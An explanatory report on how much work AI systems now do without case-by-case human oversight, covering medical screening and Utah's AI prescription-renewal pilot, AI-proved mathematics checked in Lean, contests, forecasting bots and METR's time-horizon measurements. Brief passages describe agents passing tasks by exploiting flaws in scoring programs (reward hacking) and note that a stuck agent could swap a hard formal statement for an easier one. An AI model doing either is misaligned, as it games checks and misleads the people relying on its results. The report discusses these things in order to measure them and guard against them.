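The number of missed cases and false alarms depends on how common the disease is. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 people screened have it. The system would detect about 87 of them and miss 13, and it would also refer about 84 healthy people. Specialists would examine everyone it referred, so a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary appointment. Nobody would examine the 829 people it cleared, about 1.6% of whom would have the disease. Those cases could still be detected when the screening is repeated the next year.

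The system is not meant for people who have symptoms such as persistent vision loss, have had certain eye treatments, or are pregnant, since retinal disease can progress quickly in pregnancy. The manufacturer took on legal liability for the software's errors and bought malpractice insurance.

Later studies suggest that much of the benefit comes from testing people who would otherwise go untested. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the automated test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those who received a referral to an eye specialist and education about screening. A specialist may well read a retina better than the software, but the software can help patients who would not see a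 specialist.

A good trial of one product is not evidence that others doing the same job work as well. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (Lee et al., 2021) tested seven systems from five companies on retinal images from nearly 24,000 American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, so the least sensitive system would have missed about half the patients who needed a referral.

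In Europe, some software is allowed to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for one such system, ChestLink, in 2022. It issues a finished report when it is highly confident that an X-ray shows nothing abnormal, and leaves all others to a radiologist.

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested the software on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals, using specialist chest radiologists' readings as the correct answers. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, or 99.1%. The original hospital reports had identified only 72%, though a busy radiologist may leave out a minor or already known finding. To miss so few abnormal images, the software also had to refer most of the normal ones to a radiologist. It would have correctly signed off 120 of the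 429 normal images, just under 8% of the total workload.

Even so, the software would have signed off ten abnormal images along with 120 normal ones, or about one abnormal image in every 13. The share is this high, despite the software's 99.1% sensitivity, because most of these hospital patients had something wrong with them. It would be much lower in a clinic where most people are healthy.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

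Doctors in the United States spend a lot of time renewing prescriptions for patients who have taken the same drug for years. In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses a language-model system to handle these renewals. State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so the state had to waive the relevant rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the conditions. Despite its title, all sides had signed it by late October 2025.

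A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The system compares the photo with a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it authorises 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants, and excludes controlled substances. If the answers conflict or the case looks complicated, the system must pass it to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

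Under the agreement, doctors withdraw in three stages:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the system issues the renewal and a doctor reviews it afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review a monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals.

The medical profession objected to the plan at once. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions made without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members called for the pilot's suspension on 20 April. The state refused a day later. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argues that patients were already receiving the normal standard of care,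 since a doctor still approved every renewal. That is a fair defence of the first stage, but the board was mainly worried about the later ones.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the results from the first five months, which the state published in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. When the system declined to renew and passed the case on, doctors considered it too cautious 31% of the time.

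For 1,000 requests, this comes to about 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would want more information about 65 of them, and neither doctor would accept about 22. The 97% figure is generous because a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had not agreed, so the second review could raise the score but not lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. Agreement with a doctor is also a weaker standard than the one in the retinal trial, which compared the software's results with better images of the same eyes.

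The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the system but sets no minimum rate. A second Utah pilot, in which the company Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions, does set one. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fall short.

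Even if the reviewers found no errors, they could miss rare dangers. By the formula for error-free cases given earlier, 250 correct renewals would show only that the error rate is below about 1.2%, and 1,250 would lower that limit to about 0.24%. If one renewal in 10,000 caused a severe drug reaction, the reviewers would probably see none before the third stage began.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found ways to misuse the system deliberately, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had scheduled most measurements of the system's benefits for later stages, so it had no robust evidence of them yet.

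*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automatic renewals soon, but in August, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage. In the second stage, the system starts to issue prescriptions alone. The agreement requires doctors to review every case at that stage, but Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that only 10% would be checked.

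In October the state added three more pilots to the programme, for first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, also has three stages of physician review. All three pilots could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026).

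### From checking decisions to checking systems

The companies and regulators behind these systems have replaced case-by-case checks, or plan to, with similar measures. They gather evidence beforehand, limit the conditions of use, send hard cases to people, monitor overall results and hold someone responsible for errors.

| | Waymo's taxis | Retinal screening | Utah renewals, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
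| Evidence before working alone | The company's own tests and safety argument | A trial with pass marks fixed beforehand | Doctors' reviews of early patients |
| Permitted cases | Selected cities | People with diabetes and no known retinal disease | Listed drugs that the patient already takes |
| Hard cases | Remote staff answer questions | Specialists examine referred patients | Doctors decide |
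| Watching the results | Crash reports to the regulator | Reports of faults and harm to the FDA | Monthly reports and samples |
| Who answers for errors | The company | The manufacturer | The company, on partly unclear terms |

The retinal system has the strongest evidence from before its release, while Waymo's best evidence came afterwards. Waymo decides whether each version of its software is ready using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by test results, that no unreasonable risk remains. Crash statistics can be used to check that judgement only after the cars are on the road. Utah's method falls in between, since doctors test the system on real patients but can stop a bad renewal during the first stage.

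Responsibility is least settled in Utah. The agreement leaves injured patients free to sue Doctronic, and it protects doctors from professional discipline merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal. But the health law scholar Michelle Mello considers the contract unclear about the company's accountability if an error injures a patient, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, though according to Mello the courts have not yet worked out who is liable in such cases. State slides on the pilot mention later changes to State of Utah terms to clarify liability.

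No machine in use works without oversight, if that means that no person has any role. The systems described here still have remote helpers, reviewing doctors or regulators. It is more useful to ask how many individual cases still need a person, and that number differs a great deal between these systems.

Waymo has about one remote worker on duty for every 43 cars, where ordinary taxis would need 43 drivers. In the retinal example, the software alone would decide 829 of 1,000 cases. If Utah's pilot reaches its third stage and the early rates hold, then out of every 1,000 requests, doctors would still handle the 280 that the system passes on and check a sample of 36 to 72 others, or about a third in total. A pharmacist would also handle every prescription. ChestLink works without a person checking its decisions, but only on easy X-rays, and it would leave more than 90% of the Danish ones to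 radiologists.

In most of these arrangements, the machine also decides which cases are hard. This works when it can detect that a case is beyond its abilities, as the Waymo in Austin did when it sent its question about the school bus, but not when it is confidently wrong. KataGo, for example, would not have requested human help against the ring attack, because it didn't detect the danger until too late. Doctors who see only the cases a system refers to them will never find this kind of error, so the random sample in Utah's third stage is more important than its small size suggests. Although it can't protect most individual patients, the sample can show how often the system wrongly classifies a case as easy.

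Checking a system's overall results also catches harm later than checking each decision. A doctor who reviews a prescription renewal before it goes out can prevent harm, while someone who studies monthly totals usually learns of it afterwards. This delay is reasonable when single errors are rare or mild, or when, as with Waymo, the machine causes much less harm overall than the people it replaces. It is harder to defend when nobody has yet measured the error rate well enough to know whether either is true.

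The evidence also goes out of date when the system or its job changes. FDA reviewers judged one frozen version of the retinal software, while Waymo keeps updating its cars and has to make the safety argument again for each release. Mello warns of "scope creep" in Utah, where approval of a modest use could lead to larger ones with less scrutiny. The acne pilot is a large step of this kind, because a first prescription requires a diagnosis and a choice of drug, while a renewal continues a treatment that a clinician chose and the patient has already tolerated. Good results with renewals would be weak evidence that a machine can diagnose patients and choose drugs alone.

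## Which tasks can language models do at expert level with nobody steering?

Language models work best alone on tasks that a program or formula can score, such as proving theorems, solving contest programming problems and forecasting events. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in mathematics. OpenAI says most of them came from one prompt to one agent (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that this costs very roughly $100 to $1,000.

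### Learning from answers that a program can mark

AlphaZero could learn chess from its own games because the rules settle who won. Developers train language models in a similar way on problems with checkable answers. The method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that it does more of whatever earned a reward. One common version has four steps:

1. The model gets a problem, such as a competition question with a numerical answer, and writes many separate attempts. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
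2. A program compares each final answer with the right one and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.
3. The training software subtracts the average mark from each attempt's mark.
4. It then adjusts the model so that attempts above the average become more likely and attempts below it less likely.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and 4 are right. The average mark is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. Nobody has to show the model a solution or read its working, but bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number gets the same reward as good reasoning.

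Progress has been fastest where this kind of training is easiest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability. On the three that rely heavily on mathematics and programming, models that reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, which allows only five code submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers also began giving models more computing time per answer in the same months, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the training.

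### Using the check after training

A check is just as useful after training. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. About four of the 200 answers would be right, but the user couldn't tell which without a check. A check lets software discard the failures and return a correct answer.

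In mathematics, a failed attempt wastes only some computing, as long as something reliable separates the failures from the successes. The mathematician Scott Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, relies on this to turn written proofs into code that a computer can check. A cheap model writes most of the code and gets about 80% of it right, and stronger models repair the rest. OpenAI's model failed far more often in October. It attempted about 4,000 problems, by Leech and colleagues' count. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 it published, or about 6% of all the problems it tried, a success rate that would make a bookkeeping program useless.

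That separation has to be very reliable when most attempts fail. Suppose a check passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts by the model that succeeds 2% of the time, all 200 right answers would pass, along with 98 of the 9,800 wrong ones. About a third of the accepted answers would be wrong. More attempts wouldn't lower that share, because they would add right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

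Some answers can be checked only during training. *Rethinking Verifiability* contrasts a coding task that includes tests, which an agent can run while it works, with a competition question, which can be marked only with an answer key. Developers can train a model on both, but a user with a new question has no answer key. Although the model may still be very good at such questions, it has no reliable way to identify which of its answers to discard.

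In February 2026, OpenAI attempted First Proof, a set of ten research problems that call for long written arguments. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of such arguments is hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of its ten attempts were probably right, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. The model could write proofs with limited supervision, but people had to check which ones were correct.

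### Does ease of checking predict what AI will solve?

In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei turned this pattern into a prediction that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. The best candidates for AI are tasks where people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, a computer can run many checks at once, the score closely tracks real quality, and the checker can rank answers as well as pass or fail them.

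A result from July 2026 fits the prediction very well. The Jacobian conjecture is that a function built from polynomials is reversible if it stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere (its Jacobian determinant is constant). The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Fable, found a counterexample in three dimensions. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but several input points give the same output, so it is not reversible. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that the formula fits into a single social media post. To check the counterexample, one only has to calculate the determinant and evaluate the function at those points.

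But AI clearly can't solve every task that is easy to check. More than nine in ten of the problems OpenAI's model attempted in October led to no published result, although a proof of any of them would have been far easier to check than to find. Wei's prediction is also hard to refute as worded, because a checkable task that AI hasn't solved may be impossible or may not have been solved yet.

Reinforcement learning can also help with tasks that have no automatic check. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where people mark written proofs, said its general methods can also handle tasks that are hard to verify. Wei's argument is therefore more convincing as a prediction of which tasks AI will master first than as a limit on what it can learn.

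### What Lean checks

The strictest automatic check in mathematics is a proof checker, and most of the recent results rely on Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks every line of an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. A Lean file first states the theorem formally and then gives the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results, and it rejects the whole proof if any step fails. The kernel applies the same test whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof.

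A proof that passes the checker establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions it uses (Lee, 2026, *(auto)formalization, but why*). A careful reader therefore checks the list of axioms, because a proof that includes its own conclusion as an axiom would also pass. If the proof uses only the standard axioms, the remaining risk is a fault in the checker, and rechecking the proof with a second, independently written kernel can reduce that risk.

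Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone writes it for all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, the statement becomes false, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. A model could disprove it in a line and Lean would accept the disproof, even though it has no bearing on Fermat's theorem.

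Few proofs used to go through this check because formalizing them was so slow. Thomas Hales and many collaborators took ten years to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In May 2026, a paper from Meta that was supposed to formalize 26 textbooks with AI was full of errors. In September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and about 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that it worked. By November, Anthropic needed only 30 hours. While formalizing a huge classification theorem in algebra, the start-up Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. The check is now fast enough for everyday use and can catch errors that human readers missed.

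### Who chose, guided and checked four results of 2026

The Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot, is about puzzles made of many constraints, each linking two variables so that the value of either determines the other. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can. (NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.) If the conjecture is true, then for many practical optimization problems no efficient method can do even slightly better than the standard approximation, unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently.

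OpenAI's model proved the conjecture, and the proof has a Lean certificate, which means that a formal version has passed Lean's automated check. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that, the day after the proof's release, apparently no human had understood it yet. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. Mathematicians usually accept a proof because experts have understood it, but the Lean certificate gave them good grounds to accept this one before anyone had.

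In November 2026, OpenAI's model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about polytopes, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges one may have to walk along to get from one corner to another. The conjecture held that the diameter never grows faster than some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls choosing it in 2010 for Polymath3, an open collaboration among mathematicians, which did not settle it. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts accepted the result without having looked at the proof, because it had a Lean certificate.

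The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could do much better than about n² steps for a list of n numbers, or n³ steps for a network of n points. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

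In December, Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of class groups. Class groups measure how far factorization into primes fails in other number systems. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

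| Result | Where the question came from | What people did during the work | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | Khot's conjecture; OpenAI gave it to the model | OpenAI describes most results in this batch as the product of one prompt | Lean |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | A long-standing question that Kalai promoted; OpenAI gave it to the model | Undisclosed | Lean |
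| 3SUM and shortest paths | Standard assumptions of the field | Two experts simplified and strengthened the model's proof | The same two experts |
| One case of Cohen–Lenstra | Predictions from the 1980s | Pagano guided the agents | A computer, for the main theorems |

The October batch is the best evidence that a model can do such work with nobody steering, since a person who writes one prompt can't correct the model halfway through. OpenAI has not disclosed what its staff asked the model for the Hirsch result or how far they steered it, as Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*. A prompt can also contain a lot of help, but the mathematician Andrew Sutherland described most of the prompt OpenAI published for one earlier proof as a way to make the model try hard enough. That prompt had the model split the work among up to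 64 agents in parallel, Scientific American reports.

Some of the new proofs are too long for people to check by reading them. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a central statement about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish it.

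Results without a certificate still need expert readers. By 10 October, 42% of OpenAI's 372 results had a complete certificate. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, although Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalized results "could have issues".

### Programming contests

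A programming contest has a similar structure. The organisers write an exact description of each problem and a set of hidden test cases. Contestants submit a program, and a judging system runs it on those cases within a time limit. At the 2025 ICPC, the top university contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

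A contestant, human or machine, can also check a program before submitting it. A common method is to write a second program that is slow but obviously correct, run both on thousands of small inputs and compare the outputs. This works because the problem description specifies the correct output. Programmers at work often have no such description, and their tests may be much weaker than the organisers'.

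### Forecasting

Forecasts are harder to check than proofs because nobody can score one until the outcome is known. A formula can then score it exactly, so developers can train models on past questions, as long as the models haven't already read the outcomes. But a model making new forecasts can't identify and discard the bad ones, as it can with proofs. A single outcome is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. Testing whether a model can forecast alone therefore requires comparing its record with people's over many questions.

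Since 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus has compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. If an event happens, and one side gave it probability p and the other q, the first side leads by 100 × ln(p/q) on that question. This rule penalizes overconfidence heavily, because the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the true outcome approaches zero.

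In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20.03 points, with a 95% interval from about 11 to 29, and Metaculus saw no clear sign that the bots were catching up. The gap had almost closed by spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. If the bots had given an event a 60% chance, a 20-point lead would mean the professionals had given it about 73%, and a 0.26-point lead would mean they had given it 60.2%.

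AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won it (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). In an earlier cup, people finished first and second, and an AI system from the company Preseen finished third. The cup has only about fifty questions, and Alexander warns in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that such contests depend heavily on luck. The comparison between teams is stronger evidence because it depends less on one lucky entrant.

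The result doesn't extend to every bot built on a good language model. One that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 cup. *AI forecasting in 2026* adds that it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of the serious competitors.

A second test, ForecastBench, gave a similar result to Metaculus's comparison. It compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On some of the questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, where traders bet on the outcome. According to calculations in *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. A machine could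 therefore look like an expert on those questions by copying the price, which would need nobody to steer it but would still depend on the traders' judgement.

A tie with professional forecasters suggests that the best bots can reach professional standard without a forecaster's help. Testing whether a professional could improve a bot's forecasts would require a third team, in which professionals and bots worked together.

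### Choosing the question and stating it correctly

People posed all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that many of AI's early successes in mathematics were answers to questions from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind thousands. These questions include the unit distance problem of 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Machines are starting to pose questions too. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that by April, some systems could formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with minimal human intervention. Lean can confirm that such a theorem is true, but it can't determine whether the theorem is important.

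A correct answer to a famous question may also be of little practical use. The Hirsch conjecture was important because of the simplex method, a standard way of finding the cheapest plan within given limits, which in theory moves from corner to corner of a polytope. Huiberts points out that real software uses tricks that the theory leaves out, and that a version with one of these tricks provably runs in polynomial time. The new methods for 3SUM are a similar case. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would save about 1% of the steps, before counting any extra work the method adds. Both results achieved their aim of changing what theorists believe, but someone who wanted faster software would have needed to ask a different question.

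Stating the question correctly takes much less work than checking the answer, but it still takes an expert. OpenAI released ten results in August with a list of twelve formal statements. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, a reader can check whether the translation is faithful by reading those statements instead of 249 pages of proof, though they must also understand the definitions behind them. When Leech and colleagues looked at the October results, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

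The system trying to prove a statement must also be unable to change it. In Armstrong's projects, the agents write the most important statements in Lean and then freeze them. Otherwise an agent that got stuck could replace a difficult statement with an easier one, and Lean would accept the proof.

Forecasting questions need the same care. Alexander gives "Will the US attack Iran?" as a typical Metaculus Cup question. Somebody has to decide whether a cyberattack counts as an attack before anyone can score the answers.

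## How much open-ended work can a language model finish alone?

Language models can finish many software tasks alone that would take a skilled person hours, but they still fail often. They do worse when nobody can specify exactly what a good result is in advance. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI gave the leading models some of its own everyday work. The best model met about two-thirds of the criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece.

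### Timing people to measure machines

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, measures how large a task a model can handle by timing people on the same task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

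1. METR collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out one type of file from a list of four. Writing a script that converts data between two formats takes about an hour, and the longest tasks take around 30 hours.
2. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. METR averaged the successful times with a geometric mean, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the result is two hours.
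3. Each model attempted the same tasks as an agent, several times and without help.
4. For each model, METR fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.

The curve is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, so doubling a task from one hour to two counts as the same step as doubling it from ten to twenty. It can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one in two. β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds in 80% of attempts at tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, and in 20% of attempts at tasks four times as long as its horizon.

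METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how hard a task is, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that one can leave an agent alone for two hours. Work that splits easily into independent pieces doesn't count as a long task, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks.

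People also help produce the scores. An agent can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses software to flag suspicious attempts, and then several people review them. Without that review, some of these attempts would count as successes and the horizons would be too long.

### Fast growth, uncertain numbers

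Kwa and colleagues estimated that the best models of early 2025 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A year later, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra predicted in January that the leading model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March considered that prediction much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

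The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few long tasks, and for many of those it had to guess how long a person would take. In May it added a notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update, in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. The article gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot, down from the original seven.

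The growth rate is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model rated at 40 hours might really have a horizon of 17 or 92 hours.

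Some of that error comes from how METR handles failed human attempts. On the largest group of tasks in the original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR based its task times only on those. ErnestScribbler found that including the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. Professionals new to a task failed about half the time, so a model at its horizon, where it also fails half the time, may be no less reliable than a professional new to the task.

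### What a 50% horizon is worth to an unsupervised user

If a model has a horizon of 40 hours, a full working week, someone who gives it ten week-long tasks should expect about five failures. Without an automatic check, they would have to examine all ten tasks to find the failures.

A user who wants to skip the checking needs a higher success rate, and so has to give the model shorter tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate how much shorter in 2025. Assume that an agent has the same chance of fatally going wrong in every hour of human work, however long the task is. Success then halves with each additional horizon's worth of work, like the decay of a radioactive material:

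p = 2^(−t/h)

With a 40-hour horizon, the agent has about a 1.7% chance of failing each hour. The task length it can handle at a success rate p is the horizon multiplied by log₂(1/p), which is about 13 hours at 80% and about 35 minutes at 99%.

METR's measurements are less favourable than Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Ord's model would have predicted 44 minutes at 80%. Kwa and colleagues had found the same pattern in earlier models, whose 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than their 50% horizons, rather than the about three times that Ord's model implies.

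According to a research note by METR (2026), the task length for success rate p on the logistic curve is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). GPT-5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.8. A model with a 40-hour horizon and a curve of the same shape would compare with Ord's model as follows.

| Success rate required | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, curve shaped like GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
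| 80% | 13 hours | 7 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 9 minutes |

The bottom row is extrapolated in both columns. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. But in both columns, a model that can complete a week-long task half the time is 99% reliable only on tasks that take well under an hour.

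METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon. If the failure rate is constant, the 99% horizon has to double about six times to get from 35 minutes to 40 hours. That would take two years at one doubling every four months, or closer to three if the success curve is shaped like GPT-5's.

### Why length doesn't explain every failure

GPT-5's measured success curve is flatter than Ord's constant-failure-rate model predicts. GPT-5 did worse than Ord's model predicts on short tasks, and the logistic curve fitted to its results predicts better results on long ones. For an eight-hour task, Ord's model gives GPT-5 a 9% chance of success, while the fitted curve gives it about 26%.

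Recovery from mistakes could explain part of this. Ord's model in its simplest form treats every serious error as final, but an agent that sees its code crash can go back and fix it. Kwa and colleagues list adapting to mistakes among the main reasons horizons have grown. If an agent repairs many of its errors, its success rate would fall less on long tasks than Ord's model predicts.

Differences between tasks would flatten the curve too. If some short tasks are impossible for a model and some long ones are easy, its success rate will fall only slowly as tasks get longer. METR's results for GPT-5 are good evidence of such differences. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

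A logistic curve can fit the data whether agents are recovering from mistakes or just meeting a mixture of easy and hard tasks, so a good fit doesn't show which explanation is right. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the two kinds of curve on mathematical programming problems and notes that the logistic curve needs an additional parameter for every model.

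Trying again after a failure helps much more when failures are random than when they are concentrated in certain tasks. If a model had an independent 50% chance on every attempt, it would succeed at least once in six attempts about 98% of the time. If instead a third of the tasks always succeed, a third always fail and a third are coin flips, a single attempt still succeeds half the time. But six attempts raise that only to 66%, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks that always fail.

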